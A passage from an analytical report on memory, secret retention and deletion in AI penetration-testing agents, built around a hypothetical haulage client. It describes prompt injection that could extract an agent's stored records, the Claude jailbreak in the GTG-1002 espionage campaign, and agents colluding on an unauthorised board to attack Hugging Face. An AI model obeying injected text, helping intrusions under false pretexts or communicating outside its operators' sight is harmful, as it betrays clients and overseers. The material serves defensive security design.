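6. **Store.** The lesson goes into the general store on its own, without a date or a link to the engagement. The firm keeps a provenance record, a label saying which engagement the memory came from and what derives from it, where the agent can't read it.

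The stored lesson might read: "This scanner can report an outdated version of this converter as current. Confirm the version another way before ruling out the flaw." The firm has to check the lesson for leftover target details before it purges the victim inventory, since the inventory is the best available list of words to search for.

Client details must also be removed from the search index. ReasoningBank's software finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and returns the lessons attached to them, so it must store some representation of each past task. If that representation came from the instruction "test Marrowby Freight's booking site", it could reveal the client even though the lesson doesn't. A testing firm should index its lessons by their preconditions instead.

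### How offensive agents divide their stores

Some offensive agents already keep general material separate from the target's details, though their developers did this to improve performance. TermiAgent, the agent described in *Shell or Nothing*, has a collection of ready-to-use exploits and a separate "memory tree" for the current target. The collection includes 1,378 exploits that the researchers' software packaged from public code repositories and 1,077 from Metasploit, a widely used exploitation toolkit. The memory tree branches from the target machine to its services and then to possible ways into each. Before each decision, software gives the agent only the records on the path from its current position back to the root, so an agent attacking the web server doesn't have to read about its failed attempts on the database.

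*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in PentestGPT v2. The agent's skill layer covers 38 security tools and contains multi-step procedures with alternatives for when a tool fails. Its reference material comes from public sources and describes only generic techniques. The researchers excluded published solutions to practice machines so that the agent couldn't look up the answers to its tests. A separate database holds the hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities the agent has found, and links each one to the point in the attack where the agent found it.

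This is close to the division between tradecraft and engagement secrets. After an engagement, an operator could delete PentestGPT v2's database and keep the skill layer. But the agent would also lose any lesson it had learned, such as the warning about the scanner, because neither PentestGPT v2 nor TermiAgent can move a lesson from the target's store into the general one.

PentestGPT v2 does carry over a few settings. The agent estimates the difficulty of each line of attack from four weighted signals, and the researchers chose the weights using 30 logs from other practice machines. The weights are four numbers between 0.1 and 0.4, so they can't contain a password. They also hold little experience, since task completion varied by no more than about 3% across the range of weights the researchers tested.

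AutoAttacker, a system from 2024, takes the opposite approach and reuses its own successes in later tasks. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, object that this makes the tasks in a test depend on each other. An agent might solve the tenth task only because it had already solved the third, and a different order could produce a different score. This is a sound objection to AutoAttacker's test results, but a testing firm wants its agent to do better on later jobs because of earlier ones, provided the agent carries over technique and not a target's secrets.

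### What experience from other targets is worth

None of these offensive systems' published ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) isolates the value of experience from other targets.

TermiAgent's ablation was run on 230 practice machines, and the full system broke into 118 of them. Without the ready-made exploits it broke into 83, but those exploits came from public repositories, not earlier jobs. When the researchers supplied the whole memory tree at every step instead of only the relevant path, the agent lost 79 of its 118 successes. It still had the same information about the target, so the drop came from having to read too much at once.

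Deng and colleagues added PentestGPT v2's components one after another:

| Components | Web challenges completed (of 104) | Machines compromised in a practice corporate network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 2 |
| With the skill layer | 68% | 2 |
| With difficulty-aware planning as well | 77% | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 4 |

Memory might have contributed more or less if the researchers had added it earlier. It stores information only about the current job, and they say the design doesn't address continuity between sessions.

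Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested extra memory in two generations of PentestGPT. The agents could consult notes on what they had already examined, but neither system got better results, and the older one took nearly three times as long to reason at each step. The researchers reviewed some of the older system's stalled runs and found that the agents had the evidence they needed but never turned it into a plan. The notes started empty in each run, so this experiment doesn't measure carryover either.

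Web agents provide somewhat closer evidence. Wang and colleagues kept separate workflows for each website, so their gains on WebArena are more like those from testing one client repeatedly than those from applying lessons from other clients. In a harder test on Mind2Web, they gave the agent randomly chosen workflows from other kinds of website. It got 32.6% of steps right, compared with 18.6% for an older agent without workflows, but completed slightly fewer whole tasks (0.7% against 1.0%).

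Ouyang and colleagues repeated the Mind2Web test with newer models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent with no memory got 31.9% of steps right on unfamiliar kinds of website. Workflows lowered that to 30.1%, and ReasoningBank's more abstract advice raised it to 36.6%. On 29 WebArena tasks that each involved several websites, the agent completed three tasks without memory, one with workflows and four with ReasoningBank. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but the three setups rank in the same order as on Mind2Web. Abstract advice usually reveals less about the client it came from, so a testing firm would have two reasons to prefer it if it also transfers better between clients' networks.

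A lesson can also lose its value when the model improves. Deng and colleagues found that five offensive systems completed between 27% and 39% of web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. They argue that many of the systems' special features only made up for weaknesses in older models. Stored lessons may become less useful in the same way, but a better model would not make Marrowby's password less useful against Marrowby. The firm should retest its lessons whenever it changes models and discard those that no longer help.

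Researchers could run the missing experiment simply, by testing one agent on unfamiliar practice targets with an empty memory, with cleaned lessons from other targets, and with the full records of those other targets. Comparing the first two conditions would measure how much the lessons help on new targets, and comparing the last two would show whether cleaning had removed anything useful. Keeping the memory fixed during the test would answer Gioacchini and colleagues' objection, because the order of the tasks wouldn't matter.

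### Three policies for carryover

Until somebody runs that experiment, firms have to choose a policy without knowing how much the lessons are worth. There are three main options.

| Policy | What a later session can read | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing carried over | The model's own knowledge, standard tools and public material | Every client's secrets, from all later sessions | The agent repeats its mistakes, and repeat tests start from nothing |
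| Memory confined to one client or application | That client's earlier records | Each client's secrets, from other clients' tests | The firm holds a lasting store of secrets, and new clients gain nothing |
| A shared pool of general lessons | Approved lessons from every client | Only what the cleaning and review catch | Staff have to review each lesson, and one mistake can reach every later test |

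HackerOne's *How Agentic PTaaS Reasons & Uses Context for Security Testing Workflows* describes a policy that fits partly under the first option. HackerOne offers a penetration-testing service that uses AI agents. A client can give the agents instructions, details of its systems and source code. HackerOne says it stores this material only for the length of the engagement, does not use it elsewhere, and does not train models on customers' data.

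But HackerOne does keep findings and other results under its retention policies, and it uses past results to inform later tests of the same client's programme. It also says that patterns from hundreds of engagements, such as the weaknesses typical of financial services, influence what its agents test first, which is the closest of these examples to a shared pool. HackerOne says its methods come from expert research, not from reusing confidential data. It could learn from past engagements without reusing that data if its staff turn experience into general guidance, but it doesn't explain in its documentation how they check that guidance for clients' details.

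Terra Security's *Continual Learning* describes the second option. Terra's agents save memories as they work, and users can inspect, edit and add to them. Terra says that memories never pass from one customer to another, and that the agents don't assume that what they learned about one application applies to the same customer's other applications. This also limits the damage if, for example, a customer lets an outside contractor see the memories for one application. But agents may have to learn the same thing twice if two applications share a login system.

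Terra's examples of what an agent might remember include an unusual login process and a path that leads to a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to catch intruders. Both would be useful to an intruder. Confining memory to one client stops leaks into other clients' tests but doesn't prevent theft, and the stored memory becomes more valuable to a thief with every test.

These are the companies' own accounts, and a client can't easily check them. The client should at least ask for the policy to be written into its contract, with separate terms for raw records, findings and general lessons.

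At the second haulage company, the agent would get none of Marrowby's 11 items under either of the first two policies, but with a shared pool it could get the three general lessons saved from Marrowby's exploit chain. The best default for most clients is a small shared pool of such lessons, plus confined memory for clients that ask for repeat tests. A defence contractor may still reasonably insist that nothing carry over, since nobody has shown that the contractor would gain much from it.

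### Testing the same client again

If Marrowby hires the firm again a year later, many of the records that would be dangerous in another client's test become useful. The agent can check whether Marrowby has removed the forgotten test copy, skip routes that failed and spend more time on systems it didn't reach before. HackerOne says that using past results this way makes tests more targeted and less repetitive, though it gives no measurements.

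Marrowby can consent to this in the new rules of engagement, which should specify which old records the agent may read and when that permission ends. It can renew the permission for each later test. The payroll rows shouldn't be among those records, since the firm should have deleted them long ago. The firm doesn't need to keep any passwords either, because Marrowby can supply new ones if the test requires them.

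The safest arrangement is for Marrowby to keep the file itself. The firm would hand over the records with its report, delete its own copies and get the file back when the next test begins. Similarly, when HackerOne checks repairs, its agents can read an earlier report if the client provides it. By returning the file, the client also gives explicit consent to its use. But some clients won't want to look after a detailed guide to breaking into their own systems, and a small company may store it less securely than the testing firm would.

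Old findings can also make a test worse. Terra's agents remember when a user marks a finding as a false positive, so that they don't report it again. If the user was wrong, or the software has since changed, the agent may pass over a real weakness. An employee could even mark a finding as a false positive to hide a flaw. Each correction should have an expiry date, and a change to the relevant software should cancel it. The firm can also run the first few days of a repeat test without the old file. This takes some extra time, but it shows what an intruder with no inside knowledge could find and prevents last year's results from influencing where the agent looks.

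### Keeping passwords out of the model

A firm has less to clean up afterwards if the model never receives the passwords. Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn’t* (2026) describes a separate component, which Ridge calls a harness, that sits between the testing tools and the language model. When a tool returns a password, the harness stores it and gives the model a label instead. The model can use the label in its plans, and the harness inserts the real password when a tool needs it.

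At Marrowby, the agent would read the settings file and learn that it contained a service account's password, labeled CREDENTIAL_01. It could then ask to try CREDENTIAL_01 on the scheduling server. The harness would check that the rules of engagement allowed this, and the tool would log in with the real password. If the agent asked to use it on the vehicle-tracking service, which the rules exclude, the harness would refuse. The agent's handoff notes and long-term memory would contain only the label, which is useless to anyone without access to the harness.

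Ordinary redaction, which blacks out the password, wouldn't allow this, because the agent often has to use a password several steps after finding it. A label preserves the agent's ability to do that. Deng and colleagues credit PentestGPT v2's fourth compromised machine to its ability to keep credentials for later use.

Ridge sells testing software, and its post describes a design without reporting any results. Ridge says existing benchmarks test parts of the process, such as detecting secrets, but not the whole. It also acknowledges several difficulties. The harness has to recognise a secret before it can replace it, and secrets turn up in error messages and screenshots as well as settings files. The firm can't ask an outside model whether text is sensitive without sending it the text, so detection has to run on systems the firm trusts. A strict filter may also hide file paths and vulnerability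 numbers that the agent needs. The password can still leak through debugging logs, caches and saved files that never pass through the model.

Labels also hide things that the client would want the agent to notice. A model that saw only CREDENTIAL_02 to CREDENTIAL_06 couldn't have spotted the pattern in the Marrowby administrators' passwords. The harness could look for patterns itself and tell the model that five passwords have the same structure. The report to Marrowby would then include the problem, but the description of the pattern would also be an engagement secret and need a label.

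Labels also can't protect a secret that isn't a string of characters. The note "CREDENTIAL_04 opens the backup server, and the backups contain payroll" contains no password, but it still describes the route to payroll. The harness would also let through the message about Marrowby's weekend hours, because it looks like ordinary office correspondence. Labels are worth using for passwords and access tokens, but the firm still has to clean every lesson the agent writes.

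### How lessons go wrong

Cleaning can miss a secret that the agent has put into other words. A search for Marrowby's passwords won't find "the password is the northern depot and the year it opened". The separate model in the fourth step might catch that sentence, but if it catches nine leaks in ten and 200 drafts a year contain a leak, 20 of those drafts would still reach the reviewer, who would have to spot the leaks unaided. It's better to produce fewer lessons and to reject any draft that needs a lot of editing.

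A lesson can also become too general. Wang and colleagues tried turning workflows into single actions that ran several steps without looking at the page in between. One of these, for booking flights, failed when a website responded to a city's name with a choice of nearby airports, because the agent couldn't see the choice before the next step ran. The same mistake could do damage in an intrusion. If the converter procedure omitted the precondition about versions, for example, the agent might crash a server by running the procedure against the wrong version. The agent should check each precondition on the new target before it acts, and stop if the target responds unexpectedly.

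Even a good template is useless if the agent doesn't fill in the blanks. *Shell or Nothing* reports that more than half of the attempts by an automated version of the original PentestGPT included scanning commands with a placeholder where the target's address should have been. Ordinary software can prevent this by refusing to run any command with an unfilled blank. It should also refuse to fill a blank with an address outside the current scope, in case an old client's address is still in memory.

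Identifying residue, a combination of individually harmless details that points to one company, is the hardest failure to detect. A reviewer who reads one lesson at a time may miss it, because the details can be spread over several lessons, and the agent may also put them back together. Wang and colleagues found that their agent combined simple workflows into more complex ones, such as finding a place on a map and then getting its postcode. They rightly regard this as a strength in a web agent. But an offensive agent that combined its lessons during a later engagement could produce a new chain full of that client's details, so every combination has to go through the same six steps as a new lesson. If a secret gets through, the firm has to purge the lesson that contains it.

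## Deleting target secrets and proving it

On day two at Marrowby, the agent opened a settings file and found the service account's password (item 2). To purge it, the testing firm has to find every copy that the agent and its supporting software have made since. Some of those copies are outside the agent's long-term memory. For example, the agent normally sends the model the whole session so far at each step of its loop. If the password stayed in the context window for 200 steps, the company that hosts the model received it 200 times.

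### Eight places to look

| Place | What deletion means | Whether anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw store: the file's contents and the agent's notes on them | Removing every entry that contains the password | Yes, by searching the database for it |
| Vector index: the same entries as lists of numbers | Removing those vectors and rebuilding the index | Partly. Staff can match vectors to surviving entries, but a text search finds nothing |
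| Summaries and handoff notes | Deleting each note or rewriting it without the password | Partly. A search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases |
| Scripts the agent wrote | Deleting them from the working directory, the toolkit and any saved earlier versions | Yes, if the search includes the earlier versions |
| Logs of commands and results | Removing the password, or making it permanently unreadable | Yes, if the firm knows where all its logs are |
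| Backups of all the above | Letting them expire, or destroying the key that decrypts them | Yes, by restoring one and searching it |
| The model provider's records | Deletion by the provider, under its contract with the firm | Hardly. The firm has the provider's word and perhaps an auditor's report |
| Fine-tuned weights, if the firm trained on the logs | Discarding those weights and retraining without the logs | No. A model that doesn't reveal a password may still contain it |

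Deleting an original record often leaves the records derived from it. Thomson Reuters' *Data security and privacy*, a help page for auditing software, warns customers that a deletion request removes only their raw ledger data, while the analysis results and workpapers remain available. Auditors have good reasons to keep workpapers, but a testing firm that did the same would delete the settings file and keep every handoff note that quotes it. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge an AI system's stored memory once they no longer need it, partly to stop the system from reusing the output of tools it ran in earlier sessions.

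Scripts are easy to overlook because they look like tools. If the agent wrote a script to log in to the scheduling server, it may well have put the password in the code. A tester who found the script useful might add it to the firm's toolkit, which goes from client to client. Toolkits usually have version control, which saves every earlier version of a file, so removing the password from the current version leaves it in the history.

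Backups take longer to clear than live systems. In its *Data Deletion* policy, the software company xMatters promises to purge a departing customer's data from its primary and secondary data centres within 60 days. If the testing firm had the same policy, Marrowby's password could still be in a backup while the agent was working for the second haulage company. The agent can't read backups, so this does little harm until a server fails and the firm restores it from a copy made before the purge. The password then returns to the agent's memory. The firm should therefore keep a list of deleted entries' identifiers, without their contents, and delete those entries again after every restoration.

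xMatters also describes a faster method, cryptographic erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying the key that encrypts it. If the firm encrypts each client's records with a separate key, it can make the live store and all its backups unreadable at once. The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key, and it does nothing about text that the software decrypted and saved elsewhere.

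The firm has the least control over the model provider. It can sign a contract that bars the provider from keeping requests, but it can't search the provider's servers, and a court could order the provider to preserve records it would otherwise delete. The firm can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines. It can also use software that replaces each password with a label before the text reaches the model, as in Ridge Security's design, but this works only if the software recognises every password.

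### Recovering text from vectors

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) is strong evidence that a firm cannot safely keep the vector index after deleting the text. The researchers trained a model to guess the text behind a vector. Their software converted each guess into a vector, compared it with the original and corrected the guess, repeating the process until the two vectors nearly matched. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, and 89% of patients' full names from vectors of clinical notes.

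The method did much worse on longer passages, and it needs access to the model that produced the vectors. Neither limit helps Marrowby much, because "The scheduling server accepts the service account's password" is well under 32 tokens and many firms use embedding models that anyone can download. A password of twenty random characters may be harder to recover than a note about depots and years, which is ordinary prose like most of what the researchers tested.

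An intruder can sometimes recover a password from a stored vector without reconstructing the text. The administrators' pattern allows only 180 passwords, so an intruder who could guess the rest of a note could convert all 180 versions to vectors and see which one matched. A firm should therefore treat a vector as a copy of its text and delete both together. Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and remove it during a later index cleanup, so the firm has to trigger that cleanup or wait for it before reporting the deletion as complete.

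### Getting an agent to reveal its records

Without breaking into the database, a thief may still be able to get records from a store that the agent searches. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Bo Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone who can only send requests to an agent can make it reveal what earlier users asked. The researchers gave a memory of 200 past tasks to each of two agents, one that answers questions about medical records and one that shops online. They asked each agent, in various ways, to repeat the past examples it had retrieved. With 30 requests, they extracted 50 different past queries from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

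That is a quarter of one memory and an eighth of the other, from a short series of requests. The medical agent retrieved four records at a time, so 30 requests could have exposed at most 120. More requests could presumably have exposed more.

Although the people who instruct an offensive agent work for the testing firm, this attack could still come from the target, because the agent reads whatever the target sends back. A web page at the second haulage company could contain hidden text asking for examples from similar past jobs, and a model can treat such text as an instruction. The study didn't test that route, but it still gives a firm good reason to delete old records or put them in a store that the current session can't open. If the firm only instructs the model to keep them confidential, an attacker can try to get the model to ignore that instruction.

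### Weights after unlearning

Suppose the firm has already trained a model on its engagement logs and Marrowby asks it to remove the password. Retraining from scratch without Marrowby's logs would work but may be expensive. Machine unlearning, in which developers train the model a little further to suppress particular knowledge, is cheaper, but the knowledge often comes back.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. They chose the facts so that learning one group gave no clue to the other. If unlearning had removed the facts, the model should have done badly on the rest. Instead, it regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

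*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recovered unlearned knowledge without retraining. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight. A firm could therefore test its model, find no trace of the password, and then accidentally restore the password by quantizing the model for a smaller server.

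Neither study used intrusion logs, and a password that appears in four places in a log may leave a weaker trace than a fact the model read thousands of times. Later deletion methods may also work better, but the firm can avoid depending on them. If it must train on a client's records, it can store what the model learns in an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that works alongside the original model. Deleting Marrowby's adapter then leaves the original model as it was, provided the firm has never merged the adapter into the model or used output produced with the adapter to train another model.

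### How a deletion spreads

The firm can use provenance records to find which other memories to examine. Each time the software stores a memory, it should record an identifier, the engagement, and the identifiers of all the memories in the agent's context at the time. To purge the password, the firm starts with the entry where the password first appeared and follows these links to later memories. They might lead from the contents of the settings file to a note, then to three handoff notes, a login script and the full route to payroll (item 8).

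A purge covers only the derived items on that path that would still reveal the secret. The firm deletes the login script because it contains the password. It can keep a general lesson about looking for passwords in settings files, which also derives from the discovery, because nobody could work out the password from it. Software or staff therefore have to judge whether each linked item would reveal the secret.

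That list can become very long. If a model reads forty entries and writes a summary, the software can't determine which entries the model used, so it has to link the summary to all forty. The next summary inherits those links and adds its own. Within a few days, nearly everything the agent writes will count as derived from the password. Deleting it all would destroy useful lessons, and checking it all by hand could take longer than the engagement did.

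*Memory security*, an online guide to protecting agents, warns that "a summary of summaries" loses the labels that show where information came from and how far to trust it. Ordinary software should attach these labels, because a model can't be relied on to copy them. Microsoft's *manage agentic memory safety* advises organisations to classify data when they write it to memory and to isolate memory by agent and user with deterministic access controls, which follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

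Keeping each client's records in a separate store with its own encryption key reduces this work. When the engagement ends, the firm destroys the key and has to trace only the few cleaned lessons that left the store and any copies in logs or with the model provider. If all clients shared one store, the firm would have to follow every link.

The firm needs the provenance record to find the affected lessons if a leak turns up two years later, but the record also shows which lessons came from Marrowby, and that makes some of them more dangerous. The firm should replace the client's name with a code and restrict the key to the codes to a few named staff. It can delete each record when it retires the last lesson it covers.

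### What the OWASP standard requires

The European rules for financial testing require testers to delete passwords but don't require the client to keep proof of the deletion. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, covers both deletion and proof in its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), which is specifically about systems that test on their own. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and a page from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as an "early-stage" draft.

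OWASP's *APTS*, the project's front page, sorts 173 requirements into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72, Tier 2 adds 85 and Tier 3 adds 16 for the most sensitive work, such as tests of critical infrastructure. By convention, a MUST in a standard is obligatory, while a SHOULD is a strong recommendation that a firm may depart from for good reason. Seven requirements bear most directly on a target's secrets:

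| Requirement | Title | Level | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-019 | Discovered Credential Protection | MUST | 1 |
| SE-023 | Credential and Secret Lifecycle Governance | MUST | 2 |
| TP-015 | Data Retention and Secure Deletion | MUST | 2 |
| TP-017 | Multi-Tenant and Engagement Isolation | MUST | 2 |
| TP-019 | AI Model Provenance and Training Data Governance | MUST | 2 |
| TP-020 | Persistent Memory and Retrieval State Governance | SHOULD | 2 |
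| TP-016 | Data Destruction Proof and Certification | MUST | 3 |

Judging by the requirements' titles and levels, a vendor can claim Tier 1 without meeting any requirement specifically about deletion, although it must protect the passwords its agent discovers. Proof of destruction is required only at Tier 3, so a client that wants evidence of deletion should ask for that requirement by name, even if the vendor otherwise works at a lower tier.

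TP-020, the requirement about memory, has the weakest level in the table. There is a reasonable case for this in a first draft, since some testing platforms have no memory that outlasts a session and nobody has much experience governing those that do. But a MUST could apply only to the platforms that have such memory. The mandatory rules on isolation and deletion also don't prevent some mistakes specific to memory. A vendor could separate its clients and delete Marrowby's files on schedule, but overlook the search index because it doesn't think of it as data. The phrase "retrieval state" in TP-020's title presumably covers such things. The project's front page gives a format for citing single requirements in contracts, so Marrowby could make this one binding by writing APTS-v0.1.0-TP-020 into its agreement.

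One safety feature may create another copy of the password. HO-008, a MUST at Tier 1, is titled "Immediate Kill Switch with State Dump". A kill switch stops the agent at once, and a state dump saves what it was doing so that staff can investigate. If the agent was using the service account's password, the dump could well contain it, so the firm has to add state dumps to its list of places to search.

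In May, the project adopted a template by Hinotoi-agent (2026), one of its contributors, for tracking each credential from discovery to disposal. According to the contributor's description, SE-023 covers credentials that testers use, encounter or generate, so it would include the account the agent added at Marrowby as well as the passwords the agent found. The template has fields for each credential's source, who may use it, when it was replaced or cancelled, how long the firm may keep it and how the firm disposed of it. The template is optional and adds no requirements, but a completed copy would give a client something specific to check.

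The standard does not require an outside audit. It has no certification body and accepts self-assessment, so a vendor's claim to meet it is only as reliable as the evidence the vendor is willing to show.

### Keeping logs without passwords

Logs seem to put the firm in an impossible position, because it has promised to delete Marrowby's secrets and may also have to keep a record of everything its agent did. Minimum periods for keeping audit logs vary a great deal:

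- Controls Assessment Specification's *8.10*, which describes how to check a widely used set of security safeguards, gives 90 days.
- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires 12 months, with the latest three immediately available, according to the copy published by WithPCI.
- The US military's guide to application security requires 30 months, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V-222621* (2025). The period rises to five years for applications with data on intelligence sources and methods.

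These three rules apply to different kinds of organisation, and none is specifically about testing agents. A testing firm might be subject to one through its client's contract, or to none. The OWASP list also makes log retention (AR-005) a MUST at Tier 2.

Target secrets can usually be deleted without making the logs less useful, because an auditor needs to know what the agent did but seldom needs the password it used. STIG Viewer's entry gives the purpose of the logs as tracing intruders and auditing users. A record such as "At 14:10 the agent logged in to the scheduling server as the service account, using CREDENTIAL_01" is enough for both. But if software records commands exactly as the agent issued them, as NIST recommends for human testers, the logs may contain the password.

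Deleting the password from such a log afterwards can damage the log as evidence. AR-012 in OWASP's list calls for "Tamper-Evident Logging with Hash Chains". In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering or removing an entry, even for an honest reason, breaks the chain in a way that anyone who checks it can see.

Encryption solves this if the firm sets it up in advance. The software encrypts each password before writing it to the log, with a key it keeps elsewhere, and calculates the fingerprints from the encrypted text. When the firm destroys the key, nobody can read the passwords, but the log is unchanged and the chain still passes verification. Replacing each password with an ordinary fingerprint of it would be less safe, because anyone who knew the depot-and-year pattern could calculate the fingerprints of all 180 combinations and look for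 a match.

Even with the passwords removed, the log still contains Marrowby's addresses, the order of the agent's steps and the times at which nobody responded. This makes the log itself an engagement secret, and it could remain useful to an intruder for much of a 30-month retention period. The firm should keep it for the shortest period that the law and its contracts allow, in a system the agent can't read. AR-020 in OWASP's list also requires that separation. The firm can also encrypt the whole log and leave the key with an independent third party, who releases it only if there is a dispute. Marrowby shouldn't hold the only key, because the firm may need the log to defend itself against Marrowby.

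### Evidence that a purge worked

A certificate of destruction is only the firm's statement that it deleted something. No search can prove that a copy doesn't exist elsewhere, but a firm can produce good evidence that its deletion process works, for example by planting false secrets. At the start of the engagement, staff put invented passwords into files on a practice server and let the agent find them. The agent's software then copies them into the same notes, indexes, logs and backups as the real ones. After the purge, an auditor searches for the invented passwords, including in a restored backup, and tries to get the agent to reveal them.

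Finding a false secret after the purge proves that the purge failed, but finding none is weaker evidence that it worked. If the process misses 5% of secrets at random, an auditor who plants 20 has a 64% chance of catching at least one, and would need to plant 59 to raise that chance to 95%. Real failures also tend to cluster, since a process that skips state dumps will miss every password in them. The auditor should therefore spread the false secrets across all the places in the table above and write some of them as descriptions, which are easier to miss.

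Using false secrets also avoids giving the auditor a copy of the service account's password, which the auditor would need to search for it after the purge. If the firm also wants to search for the real passwords, it has to do that last, from a list that it then destroys.

The firm should give the client a short statement of what it deleted, from which systems and when, and what it kept and why. The statement should cover data held by the model provider separately, because the firm is only passing on the provider's promise to delete it. A statement that lists an encrypted log due to be kept for another 11 months is more credible than one that says the firm deleted everything.

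### Stores that nobody planned

All these methods depend on a list of places where the agent might have put something. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of their behaviour that August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents, which the operator believed were isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

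The agents shared that information during one evaluation, so this wasn't carryover between clients. But the board held knowledge from an intrusion in a place the operator hadn't planned, so no deletion schedule would have covered it. Provenance records would have missed it too, since only the operator's own memory software writes them. A testing agent could do something similar on a much smaller scale, such as saving its notes in a shared folder on the client's server because it had run out of space.

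A firm can limit this by controlling where the agent can write. Software outside the model should block every destination that isn't on an approved list and record what the agent sends to approved destinations. The target has to be on the list because the agent can't test a system without sending it data. The testers should therefore search Marrowby's machines for leftover files before they finish. Running the agent in a disposable environment also helps, but deleting that environment doesn't delete messages the agent has already sent from it.

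### Cancelling the access itself

Deleting every Marrowby secret from the agent's memory does not change Marrowby's systems. The service account's password still opens the scheduling server and is still in the settings file where the agent found it. A criminal who gets in through the forgotten test copy can read it there. If the added account is still active, anyone who learns or guesses its password can also get in. The testers can remove anything they added, but only Marrowby can change its own passwords.

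Owners often leave leaked credentials working. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at the security company GitGuardian searched public code for access tokens to n8n, a tool that automates tasks across other software. They found 4,576 different credentials linked to 1,255 host names. Of the 896 installations they could reach, 321 (36%) accepted at least one leaked token. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use such a token to reach other credentials without exploiting a flaw in the software.

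Those figures don't show how long the tokens had been public. *The State of Secrets Sprawl* (GitGuardian, 2025) reports that 70% of the valid secrets GitGuardian detected in public code in 2022 still worked when it checked again for the 2025 report. Many of the owners of those secrets may not have known about the leak. Marrowby will have a report that lists its exposed passwords, so it should do better, but the testing firm shouldn't assume that a password has stopped working just because a year has passed.

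The order of the work matters. If the firm purges its records first, it may lose the only complete list of what Marrowby has to change. A safer sequence is:

1. The testers remove their tools and the added account, and securely send Marrowby a list of every account the agent compromised and every change it made.
2. Marrowby changes each password everywhere it works, including the servers where an administrator reused it. It also ends open sessions and cancels access tokens, because these can outlast a password change.
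3. While they still have permission, the testers check that the old passwords and the added account no longer work.
4. The firm purges its copies and sends Marrowby the statement of what it deleted.

Marrowby may be slow to finish the second step, so the contract needs a deadline after which the testing firm purges its copy of the list anyway. Marrowby will already have the list by then, and a second copy at the firm only gives thieves another place to find it.

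Marrowby should keep the list of changes for as long as it keeps backups from the period of the test, though it can leave out the passwords. If it restores the scheduling server from a copy made on day eight, the added account will come back, along with the old service password. The testing firm's agent will no longer remember either of them, so Marrowby's own staff must know to remove them again.

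## Government operators and the danger of technique itself

Marrowby can demand a purge because it hired the testing firm and agreed the terms of the test. A foreign ministry may have a good complaint when a state hacking service breaks into its network, but it has no contract that limits what the service's agent may remember. The ministry usually doesn't know the agent is there, so it can't ask for deletion, and the service won't send it a list of passwords to change.

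The job also ends differently. The testers removed the account they had added at Marrowby because they needed it only to show what an intruder could do. A service that wants to read the ministry's mail for years breaks in to get a foothold, and would count losing it as a failure. Its superiors decide how long the engagement lasts, and they may never set an end date.

### The case for keeping a target's records

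A state service has practical reasons to keep what its agent learned about a target. A testing firm moves on to other clients, but a state service may target the same ministry for decades. If the agent forgot the network map after each operation, it would have to scan the network again, which risks discovery and could crash a system. In a crisis there may be no time to find a new way in. A service watching a hostile group's servers can warn the group's next victims only if it remembers which servers to watch.

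Some records also help restrain the service. Without an inventory of its victims, the service can't remove its implants later or tell an inspector which systems it entered. But it can keep the inventory where the agent can't read it, as a testing firm can with its logs.

US officials have publicly defended retention, but of software flaws rather than passwords. Rob Joyce was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator in 2017 and had previously run the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he asked whether the government should keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He thought officials had a duty to weigh the risks and benefits. The same argument could justify keeping a foothold in such an actor's network.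 A service that spies on peaceful dissidents could also make this argument, which depends on the operation itself being justified.

### What the GTG-1002 operators kept

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one public account of a state operator's records. The company, which develops the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

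Throughout the campaign, the agent kept structured text files that recorded:

- the services it discovered
- the credentials it collected
- the data it extracted
- the exploitation techniques it used
- the progress of the whole attack

These files contained both tradecraft and engagement secrets. They let one operator take over from another and resume an attack after an interruption, much like the handoff notes in Vangeli and colleagues' experiment. The agent also kept a separate working context for each target. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group used lessons from one target against the next.

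In one database theft, the agent created an extra user account for later access. Anthropic also says evidence suggests the group passed lasting access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted from the first intrusions.

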